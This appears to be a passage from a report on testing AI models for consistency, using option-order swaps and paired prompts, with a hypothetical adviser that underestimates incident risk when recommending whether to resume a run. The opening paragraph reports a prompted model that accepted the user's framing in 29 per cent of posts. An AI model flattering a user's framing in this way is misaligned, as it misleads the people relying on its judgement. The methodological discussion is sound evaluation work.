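An evaluator who tested the model only by reversing the order of the options would have concluded that the training more than halved its inconsistency. The fall in accuracy was small and the experiment used one small model, so the result doesn't show that consistency generally makes models worse. But the researchers got an even more consistent model without training, by putting four worked examples in the prompt. Its verdict then changed with the order of the options in only 2.1 per cent of cases, but it accepted the user's framing in 29 per cent of the posts.

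Should-change pairs expose some consistent errors. Suppose the prompts describe the safeguards without giving probabilities, and an adviser always underestimates the chance of an incident by half. In the original case it would put the chance at 10 per cent for resuming and 2.5 per cent for holding, so it would expect to lose 10 units by resuming and 12.5 by holding. It would recommend resuming under every wording and pass all the should-stay pairs based on that case. But it would also recommend resuming after the true risk of resuming had fallen from 20 to 8 per cent, so the evaluator would record a missed change.

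The same adviser would pass a pair in which the true chance on resuming rises from 2 to 60 per cent, because it would estimate 1 and 30 per cent and correctly switch from resuming to holding. Extreme pairs are the easiest for judges to agree on, but an adviser has to be badly wrong to fail them. Gardner and colleagues accept a similar limit for contrast sets, which can show that a model's judgement is faulty but not that it is sound.

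An evaluator can look for the remaining errors by asking the adviser to forecast events whose outcomes will be known. Developers will learn whether a repaired safeguard passes its next round of tests, even if nobody learns what would have happened to the run they didn't resume. If an adviser gives every client the same estimate but its forecasts of such tests are regularly too optimistic, it consistently underestimates the risk.
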